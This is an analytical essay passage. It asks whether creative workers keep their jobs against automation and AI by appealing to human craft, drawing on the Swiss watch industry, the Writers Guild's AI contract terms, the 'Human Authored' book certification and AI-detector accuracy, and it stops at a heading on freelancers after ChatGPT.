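*Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (Raffaelli, 2013) follows the Swiss watch industry from 1970 to 2008. In roughly a decade from the mid-1970s, its share of world watch exports fell from 55% to about 30% by value, and from 45% to 10% by volume. Two thirds of its jobs had gone by 1983. According to Commoncog's *How Swatch Saved the Swiss Watch Industry, But Not From Quartz*, Swiss output fell from 96 million watches in 1974 to 45 million in 1983, and employment fell from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985. Quartz was the main cause but not the only one, since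 Japanese firms had already begun to mass-produce good mechanical watches in the 1960s.

Raffaelli bases his account of the recovery on 700 advertisements for Swiss watches in trade journals, reports from the industry's federation, and 115 interviews. He recorded whether each advertisement mentioned the firm's founding, called the watch Swiss, or linked the past to the future, and whether it promised usefulness, fashion or status. From the advertisements and interviews, he identifies three periods. The industry presented the watch mainly as a precision instrument until 1982, as a fashion accessory from 1983 to 1989, and as a luxury from 1990. Quartz had made accurate watches cheap, so the firms stopped competing on precision and sold heritage and craftsmanship instead.

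By 2008 Switzerland again had 55% of the value of world watch exports. Japan and then Hong Kong took the lead in the number of watches sold, and Switzerland never regained it. According to Raffaelli, the recovery came from a steady rise in the average price of a mechanical watch.

Prices can mislead here, as a rough calculation shows. Before the crisis, Swiss watches made up 45% of the world's watch exports by number and 55% by value, so a Swiss watch cost about 1.2 times the world average. At the bottom of the crisis, they made up 10% by number and 30% by value, or about three times the average price. Swiss watches had become relatively more expensive while the industry was collapsing, in large part because the makers of cheap ones had lost their customers. This is the same selection effect as with the illustrators in the first section, where the survivors' higher pay hid the people who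 had left.

The export share for 2008 doesn't measure how many jobs came back, either. A country can regain its share of the money with far fewer workers if each watch sells for much more. The 1985 employment figure comes from before the luxury period, so it doesn't show where the industry ended up. The owners of famous brands clearly gained, but someone who had assembled inexpensive watches in 1970 probably benefited little from the revival twenty years later.

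The appeal to craft may not have caused the recovery. Raffaelli chose an industry that had recovered and did not compare it with a craft that made similar claims but disappeared. Advertisements are much better evidence of what firms wanted buyers to believe than of why people bought. *The Renaissance of the Swiss Watch Industry*, a 2006 dissertation, describes Swiss firms cutting production costs and adopting quartz while they repositioned their products. The fashion period began in 1983 with Swatch's first line of watches, which were quartz.

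Mechanical watches aren't necessarily handmade, as Japanese factories had shown in the 1960s. A person who buys one may be paying for a famous name, an old mechanism or a way to display wealth, and only partly for a watchmaker's labour. The encyclopedia article *The Swiss Watch Industry* attributes the revival largely to marketing and brand management. The recovery shows that an obsolete technology can become a luxury, but it is less direct evidence that buyers will pay for work done by hand.

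### What the buyers were paying for

The cinema musicians aimed their campaign at audiences, but their employers were theatre owners, who wanted to fill seats. A filmgoer who mildly preferred an orchestra couldn't buy a separate ticket for it and would usually see the film anyway. To justify keeping a fifteen-piece orchestra, an owner would have needed about $46,800 a year in extra ticket sales to offset the saving from recorded music.

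A watch buyer chooses directly between mechanical and quartz, keeps the watch for years and wears it where others can see it. The watchmaker's work may be hidden inside the case, but the brand on the dial is visible. This fits Veblen's explanation that people value handmade goods as a display of wealth. A pit orchestra playing in the dark during a film gave its audience nothing comparable to show off.

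Control over supply mattered in both cases. Swiss firms owned their brands, so no competitor could lawfully sell a watch under the same name. Raffaelli also describes a government project to protect the Swiss identity of the country's products, especially watches. But such protection covers where a watch comes from, so it can benefit Swiss quartz watches too. The musicians' union had strong contracts with theatres, but it could not stop a Hollywood studio from supplying all of them with the same soundtrack. It regained power only when it withheld new recordings.

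American theatres employed about 81% fewer musicians in 1950 than in 1926, and Swiss watchmaking had 63% fewer workers in 1985 than in 1970. Weber and the watch firms made similar appeals to art and tradition, but the firms had a product that rich people could buy one at a time. I think that difference mattered more than how well either argued.

### Work that can be copied at no cost

The watchmakers' success is a poor guide for writers or programmers, because each additional watch takes additional work. Suppose 1,000 people want a watch that takes ten hours of skilled labour. Watchmakers then have 10,000 hours of work, and if the number of buyers doubles, so do the hours. Suppose instead that a novelist spends 1,000 hours on a book. If twice as many people want to read it, the novelist may earn twice as much without writing any more. A premium for human-made books could therefore make a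 few authors richer without creating many jobs for authors.

The advertisement about 300 musicians in Hollywood had already described this problem. Even if every filmgoer had insisted on music played by people, those 300 could have supplied the whole country with recordings. Copying also increases competition among the people who remain. On today's streaming services, for example, recording musicians face more competition because a listener can choose any recording instead of the best band in town. Live performance is different because musicians have to turn up each night, as chess players do for each tournament. The union's fund made use of this difference by collecting a small fee on each copy and spending the money on concerts.

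The recording ban applies even less well to AI. Petrillo's opponents had large stocks of old recordings but could not make new songs from them, so they eventually needed the musicians. A company with a trained music generator can produce new songs during a strike. Musicians who refused to record would put much less pressure on it, unless a law or contract also stopped it from using or selling the generated music.

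## Hollywood screenwriters and the contract limits on AI

In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that limits what employers can do with AI-generated work. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), negotiates a Minimum Basic Agreement every few years with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the studios. The agreement sets the minimum fees and conditions that companies must offer writers.

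OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, shortly before a new round of negotiations. Studios were already trying to give more work to fewer writers, according to Henerson (2026) in the guild's magazine, and AI looked like another way to do it. The dispute over AI contributed to a strike that lasted 148 days and ended in September 2023. Like the recording ban of the 1940s, the strike pressured employers and did not depend on audience preferences.

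In LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, one writer stated the human-element claim behind the AI terms: "AI generated work is not creative work. It is not literary material." The agreement uses "literary material" to mean the stories, outlines and scripts that companies pay writers to produce. Once the guild had its claim written into that definition, the claim affected fees and credits whether or not studio executives agreed with it.

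### The terms of 2023

WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of guidance for members, lists the contract terms. Neither generative AI nor older AI tools, such as those for visual effects, count as writers, so nothing they produce can count as literary material.

Source material is an earlier work, such as a novel, that a writer adapts into a script. An adaptation usually pays less than an original script. WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) sets a minimum of $173,215 for an original high-budget screenplay with a treatment (a prose outline) and $150,139 for a non-original one. The writer of an original story can also keep "separated rights", such as payments for sequels, even though the studio owns the script. If AI text counted as source material, a studio could generate a rough story and treat the writer as having only adapted it. Under the 2023 terms, AI text that a company gives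 a writer doesn't count as source material and can't disqualify the writer from those rights.

This rule has a gap. The WGA (2023) summary says without qualification that AI-generated material will not be source material, but WGA West's fuller description covers only material not "previously published or exploited". A studio might therefore adapt an AI-written novel that is already on sale and treat it like any other book.

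A company must tell a writer if anything it gives her contains AI-generated material. These terms don't require the company to tell the audience, so the agreement creates no label that could lead people to pay more for human-made work. A writer may use AI if the company consents and she follows its policies, but the company can't require her to use it.

The guild also reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is illegal, though Good Morning America pointed out that the deal did not prohibit such training. This dispute is about ownership and is separate from the claim that professions fare better against AI when they insist on a human element.

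### A studio hands over an AI draft

Suppose a studio gives a writer a complete AI-generated screenplay for a film that will cost at least $5 million, and asks her to replace nearly all of it. The fees below are the minimums for the year starting in May 2026.

Without the AI rule, the studio could treat the draft as an existing screenplay and hire her for a "page-one rewrite", which has a minimum fee of $57,500. An ordinary rewrite would pay less. The studio could also argue that the story was already in the draft, which would weaken her claim to a story credit and to separated rights.

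Under the rule, she counts as the first writer. The minimum for an original screenplay without a treatment is $126,899, with $92,305 for the first draft and $34,594 for the second. The total is more than twice the rewrite fee, and the first draft alone pays about 60% more than a rewrite. If nobody else works on the script, she can take sole credit for the story and the screenplay and claim separated rights.

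The illustrator's client in the earlier example saved $495 by choosing AI. The studio saves nothing on the writer's minimum fee, although the AI draft might save time. Closing the gap also costs the studio little, since $126,899 is at most about 2.5% of the cost of a $5 million film. This probably made the rule easier to win than it would be for an illustrator, whose fee may be most of what the client spends. Well-known writers negotiate fees far above the minimum, so the rule matters most to writers who can't.

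However, the rule takes effect only when a studio hires a writer. None of the AI terms that WGA West lists requires a studio to hire one for every film. A studio that wanted to shoot an AI script unchanged would instead face an obstacle in copyright law.

### Why studios need human authors

US copyright protects a work only if a human created it. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule in 2019, when he applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed with the Office in 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The rule still stands, but the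 law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the Court could take up the question in a later case.

Thaler's case was unusually simple because he said no person had made the picture. A script that mixes human and AI writing is harder to judge. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that writing prompts does not generally give a person enough control over the output to be its author. But a person can hold copyright in the parts she wrote herself, and in the creative way she selected, arranged or changed AI material. Using AI as an aid does not cancel that protection.

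A film made from an AI script would still contain protected work by its director, actors and crew. But other companies might be free to copy the AI-generated dialogue and characters, a serious problem for a studio that hoped to make sequels. The alliance raised the issue in May 2023, early in the strike. It said that writers wanted to use AI without changing how credits were decided, and that this was complicated because AI material can't be copyrighted. The WGA's *Memorandum of Agreement* of 2023, the full text of the deal, therefore lets a company refuse to let a writer use AI if doing so could weaken the copyright.

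Copyright gives studios a reason to keep human authors that has nothing to do with taste. But it protects jobs only weakly, because it doesn't depend on how many people write a script or what they earn. One person who thoroughly rewrites a machine's draft may contribute enough authorship for copyright to cover the new material, and the guild's agreement requires the studio to pay that person as the first writer.

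### The 2026 agreement

The guild and the studios reached their next deal in April 2026, after about three weeks of talks and without a strike. The alliance said in a statement that it wanted to support "long-term industry stability" (Fortune, 2026). The agreement runs for four years, until 1 May 2030.

The Writers Guild of America agreed the WGA (2026) memorandum with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers and the television networks. The memorandum keeps all the AI protections of 2023, including the companies' promise to meet the guild and discuss how they use AI. It adds one requirement, which is that companies must notify the guild when they license members' scripts for AI training, and discuss the licence if the guild asks.

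The duty to notify applies only if an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and uses the scripts to train a commercial AI system open to the public. It does not appear to cover a studio that trains a private system for its own use. The discussion must address payment to writers, "if any", so the clause does not guarantee them a share.

The new requirement does not strengthen the rule about who counts as a writer. Members gained more from the rest of the deal. Most minimum fees rise by 1.5% in the first year and 3% in each of the next three, about 10.9% in total. Companies will also put a projected $280 million in new money into the health fund, which needed it partly because fewer members had jobs.

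### Enforcement and ways around the rules

After members ratified the deal, Tom Fontana, president of the eastern branch, said in a WGA announcement that the guilds would now turn to enforcing it. Enforcement depends heavily on what writers notice and report. WGA West asks members to contact it if a company gives them AI material or asks them to use AI. Its page, updated in November 2026, lists court briefs and campaigns for new laws but no arbitration over the AI terms. That absence is only weak evidence that studios comply, because a writer may not recognise an AI draft if the company fails to disclose it.

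WGA West tells writers to refuse if a company asks to have AI transcribe their pitch in a meeting, because a transcript gives the company written material for free. The company could then own a usable outline without having hired anyone to write it.

### Why writers lost work

The table combines several guild figures, which show large losses since 2022 but measure different things and cover different years. The guild counts television jobs by season, and one writer can hold more than one job.

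| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television writing jobs | 3,138 (2022–23) | 1,819 (2023–24) | −42% |
| Film and television writers' earnings | $1.89 billion (2022) | $1.29 billion (2023) | −32% |
| Employed screenwriters | 2,445 (2020) | 2,149 (2024) | −12% |
| Films released under the agreement | 198 (2022) | 197 (2024) | −1% |

TheWrap's *Writers' Earnings Plunged 32% After WGA Strike, Decline of 'Peak TV'* (2024) reports that writers' earnings fell by $603 million, or 32%, in 2023. Writers were on strike for 148 days, or 41% of the year, which is enough to explain the fall even without AI.

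Most of the television jobs were lost because companies made fewer series. In a letter to members, the WGA (2025) reported about 37% fewer series in the 2023–24 season than in the one before. If the average series had kept the same number of writers, the drop in series alone would have removed about 1,160 jobs, or 88% of the 1,319 lost. The remaining roughly 160 might reflect smaller staffs, and AI could have contributed to that.

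The losses were also spread fairly evenly by rank. TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes* reports that writers at the level of co-executive producer or above lost 642 jobs, or 40%, which implies that those below them lost about 44%. If AI had mainly taken over simpler tasks, junior writers would probably have done much worse. The guild blamed viewers cancelling cable subscriptions, cuts in streaming series, and the studios' slowness in settling the strike.

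Film is harder to explain, because the number of releases hardly changed. Yet in the first three quarters of 2024, the number of working screenwriters fell 15% and their total earnings fell 6%, according to the WGA. Films take years to make, so studios may have been releasing older scripts while ordering fewer new ones. AI could also be a cause. The figures imply that average earnings per working screenwriter rose by about 11%, because of the same selection effect as among the illustrators who stayed in business.

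Work for screenwriters had not recovered by 2025, more than a year after the strike ended. WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, a summary of a Deadline report, says that 27% fewer members of WGA West had any earnings that year than at the peak three years earlier. Entertainment jobs in Los Angeles fell by 25% between 2022 and 2025, according to an Otis College report cited by the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a critic of the 2026 deal. Many of those jobs were in camera crews and set construction, which a text generator can't do. The similar losses suggest a common cause, such as fewer productions or production moving to places with higher subsidies, and that the AI terms did not protect writers from the wider decline.

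Even the residuals that writers receive when companies reuse their films and series have fallen. Фильм Про's *Конец потокового Клондайка* (2026), a Russian article based on a Variety report, reports that streaming residuals fell from $346.6 million in 2024 to $330.7 million in 2025. AI is an unlikely cause, since these payments come from scripts that people have already written.

None of this measures the effect of the AI terms. That would require similar figures for scriptwriters outside the guild, whose employers don't have to follow the terms. It would also require more recent data, because AI probably had little effect on series staffed in 2023 and today's systems are much better at writing scripts.

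### Protected fees, fewer writers

The studios can argue that they gave up little and kept useful freedom. They can still use AI elsewhere in production, and writers may use it with the studios' consent. If AI makes films and series cheaper, studios may make more of them and hire more writers, but employment data up to 2025 show no such growth.

*AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (Labor Relations Ink, 2023), from a labour-relations consultancy, argues that the AI terms protect studios as much as writers and are not necessarily a union victory. This is partly right, because copyright already gave studios a reason to want a human author. But copyright would not have made them pay $126,899 for work they could have called a $57,500 rewrite, so the guild can fairly take credit for the difference.

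Other critics think the terms concede too much. Grindley observes in *A Pyrrhic Victory* that the terms try to curb AI while assuming that people will use it. Suppose, for example, that studios order 100 scripts a year and each writer finishes two, so there is work for 50 writers. If writers choose to use AI and finish three each, 33 or 34 can do the same work. The studios would still be following the agreement, with every script earning its full minimum and every writer properly credited, but about a third of the writers would have no work.

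Some of the guild's rules protect jobs more directly. From 2027, for example, more streaming and pay-television series will have to employ two writers during filming in addition to the showrunner, who is in charge of the series. Like the projectionists' staffing agreements after sound film arrived, this creates work whether or not the public cares who does it, but only on series that are ordered.

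Job losses also weaken benefits for those who remain. According to the WGA summary of the 2026 deal, a writer must earn nearly $190,000 a year for contributions to cover the average cost of her own health care. The health fund came under strain as fewer people worked. From July 2027, a writer will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for coverage, up from $46,759. The increase will be hardest on newcomers and others with little work.

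The agreement expires in 2030. In 2023 the studios had no software that could write good scripts in place of the striking writers. If they have it by 2030, another strike will put less pressure on them, and the guild will have to rely more on copyright and on the support of actors and directors.

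## Book authors and the "Human Authored" label

Most book authors could not win a contract like the screenwriters'. They sell to many different publishers or directly to readers on Amazon, so a strike would put little pressure on anyone. The Authors Guild, the largest professional organisation for writers in the United States, instead launched a label, "Human Authored", in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, spoke at the time of "the reader's desire for human connection". Like the cinema musicians' advertisements, the label appeals to the public, but a reader who agrees with it can buy a labelled book instead of another.

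### How an author gets the mark

At first only Authors Guild members could use the mark, and only for books by a single author. In March 2026 the Guild opened the scheme to anyone with a book published in the United States. Non-members prove their identity to Veriff, an outside company that checks identity documents online. They enter the book's details, pay $10 and sign a licence promising that a person wrote the text. Members sign the same licence but pay nothing and skip the identity check, according to the Guild's *Human Authored Certification* page. The book then gets a number in a public database, and the author may print the mark on the cover and copyright page.

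The Guild lets authors register up to ten titles a year without special permission, while Amazon allows ten new titles a week. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass describes a man who tries to fill Amazon's quota and has 445 books on sale, all written by ChatGPT. The Guild's limit would stop him from certifying most of them even if he lied.

The Authors Guild does not check a book's text before issuing its "Human Authored" mark. The *Human Authored FAQ* explains that the Guild knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated writing, so it relies on the law. The label is a certification mark, a kind of trademark that its owner licenses to people whose goods meet a standard, as with gluten-free labels. Anyone who prints the mark without a licence infringes the trademark. An author who has a licence but used AI to write the text also breaks a contract, and may be defrauding her readers. The Guild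 looks for misuse and asks the public to report it. It can then demand that the author stop, ask shops to remove the book, or sue.

In March 2026 the publishing journalist Jane Friedman criticised the scheme in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, which also printed Rasenberger's reply in full. Rasenberger argued that few authors would risk a liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a fraudulent certificate. But the risk depends on how likely the Guild is to prove its case. If, for example, a false certificate would earn an author an extra $500 in sales and losing in court would cost her $200,000, she would profit on average from lying if her chance of losing were below one in 400. Without a reliable test, the Guild would need other evidence, such as saved chats or a witness. Rasenberger also expects any lawsuit to cost at least six figures, and the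 Guild has no large fund for litigation.

People may have little reason to cheat for now, because the mark may not raise sales. If it ever does, more people will have a reason to lie, and the Guild will need a better way to catch them.

### Which uses of AI the rules allow

The Guild requires that a book contain no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text. An author may accept corrections from a spelling or grammar checker, but she can't have AI rewrite whole sentences. She may use AI to suggest a title or compile an index. The certificate doesn't apply to cover art, but the Guild doesn't allow the mark on a cover with AI-generated art.

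The rule on brainstorming has changed. The Guild's announcements in January 2025 and March 2026 allowed AI for research and brainstorming as long as a person wrote the text, and the second also mentioned outlining. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* called these exceptions disappointing, and authors complained to the Guild. The Authors Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* then removed "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the definition because a detailed AI outline could replace much of the author's creative work.

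As of late November 2026, the online FAQ permits AI brainstorming and outlining "only at a very high level", and only as preparation. Using AI to develop characters and plot "falls outside of the spirit" of the scheme, even if no AI text appears in the book. But the definition that authors sign still covers only the text, so it is unclear whether a novelist who took her whole plot from a chatbot and wrote every sentence herself would have broken her contract.

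Two sister organisations use the "Human Authored" name with looser rules. The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, launched its scheme at the London Book Fair in March 2026. Members sign a declaration about their text. *AI and Copyright*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, lists brainstorming and research among the permitted uses of AI. The Writers' Union of Canada's scheme began in November 2026, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* page explicitly allows AI outlining as well.

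| | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may register | Any author of a book published there | Society members | Union members |
| Which books | Any date | 2020 onwards | 2020 onwards, single author |
| AI for brainstorming | Only at a very high level | Allowed at launch | Allowed |
| Reported registrations | 5,000 titles (March 2026) | Over 2,000 titles (September 2026) | Nearly 100 authors (first day) |

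Readers who see the words "Human Authored" are unlikely to know any of this. Other certifiers use different standards. Verify My Writing, a commercial service, runs a manuscript through the AI detector Pangram and awards a seal if it scores at least 95 out of 100 for human writing. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes another certifier, Authortegrity, which planned to certify books with as little as 50% human-created content.

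Writers disagree about how much AI is acceptable. In October 2026 the Society of Authors withdrew its Ethical AI Charter about a week after launching it, according to The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash*. An organisation that represents thousands of authors will find it hard to write one definition that satisfies them all.

### Registrations and sales

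By March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles in the United States, according to Rasenberger. The Guild had more than 15,000 members at the launch, so roughly a fifth of them took part in the first fourteen months. *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) reports that over 1,400 authors had joined the British scheme by September, or about 11% of the Society of Authors' 12,500 members. At a romantic novelists' conference in July, Society staff found that most of the members they met had registered their books.

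These numbers show that many authors want a label, but they don't measure demand among readers. The Guild has promoted the mark as a "competitive advantage". Friedman replied in March that no study had shown a higher market value for certified books and that publishers did not seem eager to certify them. No such study appears to have come out since, and neither organisation has published sales figures for labelled books.

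A few publishers are interested. Kevin Duffy, founder of the small literary press Bluemoose Books, told Cambridge researchers that it would put an AI-free stamp on its covers and let the public decide. Friedman's copyeditor, who reads a lot of fiction on Amazon's subscription service Kindle Unlimited, would also welcome a dependable way to tell which books people wrote. But readers in Abel and Johnson's study bid about the same for the end of a story whether or not they knew that ChatGPT had written it. An online bookshop could test the label properly by showing it to a random half of the visitors to a book's page and comparing sales.

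The mark is also still rare. The 5,000 certified titles equal about 0.1% of the 4.17 million that publishers and self-publishing authors registered in the United States in 2025 alone. One author quoted by Friedman worried that shoppers would assume every book without the mark was AI-generated, which would currently be wrong for a very large number of books.

The schemes also have a political purpose. The Guild is campaigning for a law that requires the disclosure of AI-generated content. Amazon requires authors to tell it when they have used AI but, according to Rasenberger, does not tell customers. The Society of Authors wants technology companies to be required to label AI-generated content. The British scheme is partly a way to press the government for such a law, so its organisers could count it as a success even if it did not increase book sales.

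### A promise that nobody checks

Friedman's main objection is that certification means little without independent verification. She worries less about scammers than about ordinary authors who are not entirely honest, or who think their own use of AI is acceptable. After talking with small presses that had run manuscripts through Pangram, she suspected that between 25% and 50% of non-fiction works contained some AI-generated or AI-assisted text, though she calls this a hunch.

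The Guild replies that publishing already depends on unchecked promises. An author who signs a book contract guarantees that the work is original, and the publisher relies on that guarantee without investigating. This is a fair answer to the charge that a signed promise is worthless. But chatbot writing is harder to catch than plagiarism, because there is usually no original text to compare it with.

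In *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans*, the novelist John Degen (2026), who worked on the Canadian scheme, rejects the demand for proof. He describes the logo on his own mystery novel as a promise to the reader. That makes sense when readers already trust the author, but it helps much less with a stranger's book on Amazon, where a buyer has no more reason to believe the logo than the author's name.

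Friedman also thinks that authors want certification out of anger and professional insecurity, and that having to advertise one's humanity may be a sign of weakness. But readers have begun to distrust books without a label, so the authors who sign up are responding to a real problem, whatever their motive.

### Suspicious readers and unreliable detectors

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. Dibia used an AI model to score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and checked its scores against a second model's. About 4.4% of the reviews raised the suspicion. The share was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI, which leaves about 3% for the other seven categories combined, though each of them, including gardening, had at least one such review.

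Some reviewers had good evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or leftover chatbot replies in the text. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. A label is unlikely to satisfy these readers, because their real complaint is that the book is bad. The sample deliberately included many harsh reviews that other customers had found helpful, so the percentages describe the criticism shoppers are most likely to see, not what readers in general think.

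Most people are poor at recognising AI prose. Dibia cites six experiments with 4,600 participants, who were right 50–52% of the time, about the same as chance. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. People who use chatbots for their own writing every day do much better, at least with non-fiction.

Detection software can do better than most readers and still harm innocent authors. Suppose a prize receives 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them written by AI, and the organisers use a detector that catches 90% of AI manuscripts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. It will flag 90 AI manuscripts and 18 human ones, so one in six of the accused authors will be innocent. If AI wrote only 10 of the manuscripts, the same detector will flag 9 AI manuscripts and about 20 human ones, and more than two thirds of the accused will be innocent. Organisers who don't know how many entries AI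 wrote can't tell what share of the accused are innocent. Real error rates also vary sharply with how the author produced the text.

The best-known dispute of 2026 concerned *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that Mia Ballard first self-published. Online reviewers suggested that Ballard had used AI, partly because of a detector's results. After the New York Times reported this in March, Hachette cancelled the American edition and halted distribution in Britain, according to Indie Author Magazine's *US, UK Author Societies Join Forces to Help Identify Human Authored Works*. Ballard denies using AI but has said that a friend who helped edit the book may have done so. Pangram, an AI detector, put the novel at 78% AI, but a detector can't show who added the text or whether the author knew.

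The Guild's mark would not have settled this. Rasenberger says an author is liable if she registers a book she knows contains AI-generated text. An author whose editor had secretly used a chatbot could sign the licence in good faith, but her book would not meet the standard.

Most accusations are much smaller. Fantasy writer Sarah Beran received a one-star Amazon review suggesting that ChatGPT had written her book. She avoids AI as far as she can, even in her marketing. She decided not to fight the review because making a fuss can do as much damage as ignoring it. She thinks an outside certificate could help, though she doesn't expect it to stop the accusations.

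Degen believes that much of the early effort to expose AI users has targeted emerging authors of colour who had won prizes or desirable contracts. He gives no figures to support this allegation. But a debut author is less able to defend herself than a novelist with decades of published work, because she has no earlier books to point to, and she may lose her only contract.

### Authors who admit to using AI

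Disclosing AI use can hurt an author's chances of being published. In *Confessions of an award-winning AI memoirist*, an opinion essay for Fortune, Luke Stoffel (2026) describes writing a memoir with AI and disclosing it. Stoffel is dyslexic and could not afford an editor, so he used AI as a copy editor and to argue about structure. The book won an award from the Independent Book Publishers Association, whose judges knew how he had written it, but he writes that agents and publishers disappear as soon as he explains his method. When he ran the essay itself through Pangram, an AI detector, it scored 82% AI, though he says the ideas and the argument are his own.

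This account comes from a single author with books to sell, and agents turn down most authors for many reasons. But it fits the finding by Raj and colleagues that readers penalise AI assistance as harshly as full AI authorship. The "Human Authored" scheme doesn't help such authors, since it has no label for a book that a person wrote with substantial but honest use of AI.

Some prizes accept AI-assisted books, while others, such as the Foreword awards, ban AI-generated content. When the organisation behind the Nebula Awards for science fiction adopted a strict ban, Friedman objected that it was not a real policy unless someone enforced it with detection tools. According to Stoffel, she would prefer to let writers choose their tools and to judge the finished work rather than the process.

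### What happened to sales of self-published fiction

The best sales evidence comes from Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They collected 14,419 genre novels self-published between January 2023 and March 2026, ran the full text of each through the AI-text detector Pangram, and matched the books to daily Amazon sales. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

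| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books without AI text sold better on average, but buyers had no label to go by, so the difference isn't a premium for human-made work. Their authors may have been better writers, or better known. Books with more than 25% AI text rose from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about a fifth in the second quarter of 2026, though many of them still sell very little. Krass mentions a romance writer who published 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, about 250 per book. But eight books linked to one author name brought in $1.7 million before Amazon took its commission.

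Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI books are diluting the market, meaning that new titles arrive faster than readers' spending grows. The number of titles in their sample with sales in a given quarter rose 19.2-fold over about three years, while quarterly revenue rose only 8.9-fold. These figures exaggerate the problem because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. The number on sale was therefore bound to rise, and books usually sell fewer copies as they age.

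A better comparison uses the same period in each book's life, from advance orders to 90 days after publication. On this measure, revenue per selling book fell between 2023 and 2025 in six of the eight genres, and in seven of the eight for books without AI text. The second result matters more to human authors because it shows that the decline was not just low-earning AI books pulling down the average. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text had spread latest and least, and revenue per selling book without AI text rose 35%.

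The pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales from human ones, but the comparison covers only eight genres, and tastes may have changed for other reasons. A growing supply of human-written books could also reduce what each one earns. Any errors by Pangram would put some books in the wrong group.

If dilution is the cause, a label could help only readers who look for it. A romance reader who searches the Guild's database avoids the AI books, but one who picks from Amazon's recommendations still has to find the human author among the rest. Losses were also worse in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited, where subscribers choose from a shared library without paying for each book and so have less reason to look for a guarantee before trying an unlabelled one.

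### Novelists' fears and incomes

In the most detailed survey of novelists, Clementine Collett of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 people who work in fiction publishing in Britain between February and May 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 51% of the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 85% expected it to reduce their income. Those are forecasts, but 39%, about 100 people, said AI had already reduced their income. The published summaries do not give the amounts they lost. Novelists who felt threatened may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

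*UK Authors Launch 'Human Authored' Logo to Mark Books*, an online news item from March 2026, reports that 86% of authors say AI has reduced their earnings, much higher than the earlier 39%. The newer figure is second-hand, and the difference may come from who answered the question rather than any change over time.

Respondents to the Cambridge survey thought genre fiction was in the most danger. Two thirds listed romance authors as extremely threatened, and about 60% said the same of thriller and crime writers. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) reports that they saw literary fiction as the least at risk. The Amazon data support their concern about genre fiction, but the data come almost entirely from self-published books, while 90% of the surveyed novelists worked with traditional publishers. No comparable sales study covers literary fiction, so its safety is still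 a matter of opinion. It may well be safer because its readers often follow particular authors, but they did so before books carried "Human Authored" labels.

Some respondents imagined a market in which human-written novels become a luxury and AI fiction is cheap or free. The novelist Tracy Chevalier, who later helped to launch the British label, feared that readers would choose books the way they choose jumpers, which most people buy machine-made because hand-knitted ones cost more. Swiss watchmakers prospered in a luxury market, but luxury novels would support few novelists, because one author can supply every reader who wants a particular book.

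Many authors are also seeking payment for the use of their books in AI training, which is a separate strategy from the label. In the Cambridge survey, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to ask permission and pay first.

Few authors lived on their books even before ChatGPT. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022. According to Collett, most rely on other work, such as freelance copywriting and translation, and that work is disappearing because of AI. A novelist can lose much of her income even if her book sales don't fall, and a "Human Authored" label on her novel doesn't help her win back copywriting clients.

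## Freelance writers, translators and illustrators who sell work by the piece

A shop that orders 200 product descriptions seldom cares who writes them. The text runs without a byline, and the shop mostly wants it to be clear, accurate and on time. Much translation and commercial illustration works the same way. Such work is about as interchangeable as paid writing and drawing get, and it includes the copywriting and translation that many novelists rely on for income.

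Freelancers sell a lot of this work through online labour platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com. A client posts a job with the required skills and a budget. Freelancers bid with a price and a deadline, or the client invites some of them directly. The client chooses one, pays a fixed price or by the hour, and can leave a public rating. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) cites an estimate that 8.5 million people had found work this way by 2020, 2.3 million of them full-time.

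Clients on these platforms distinguish between freelancers. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, estimate that a difference of one standard deviation in workers' characteristics affects demand as much as a 38% difference in wages. The average client also considers only 18 people before hiring, which limits competition between similar workers. A freelancer with a good record therefore had an advantage that AI could take away.

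### The months after ChatGPT

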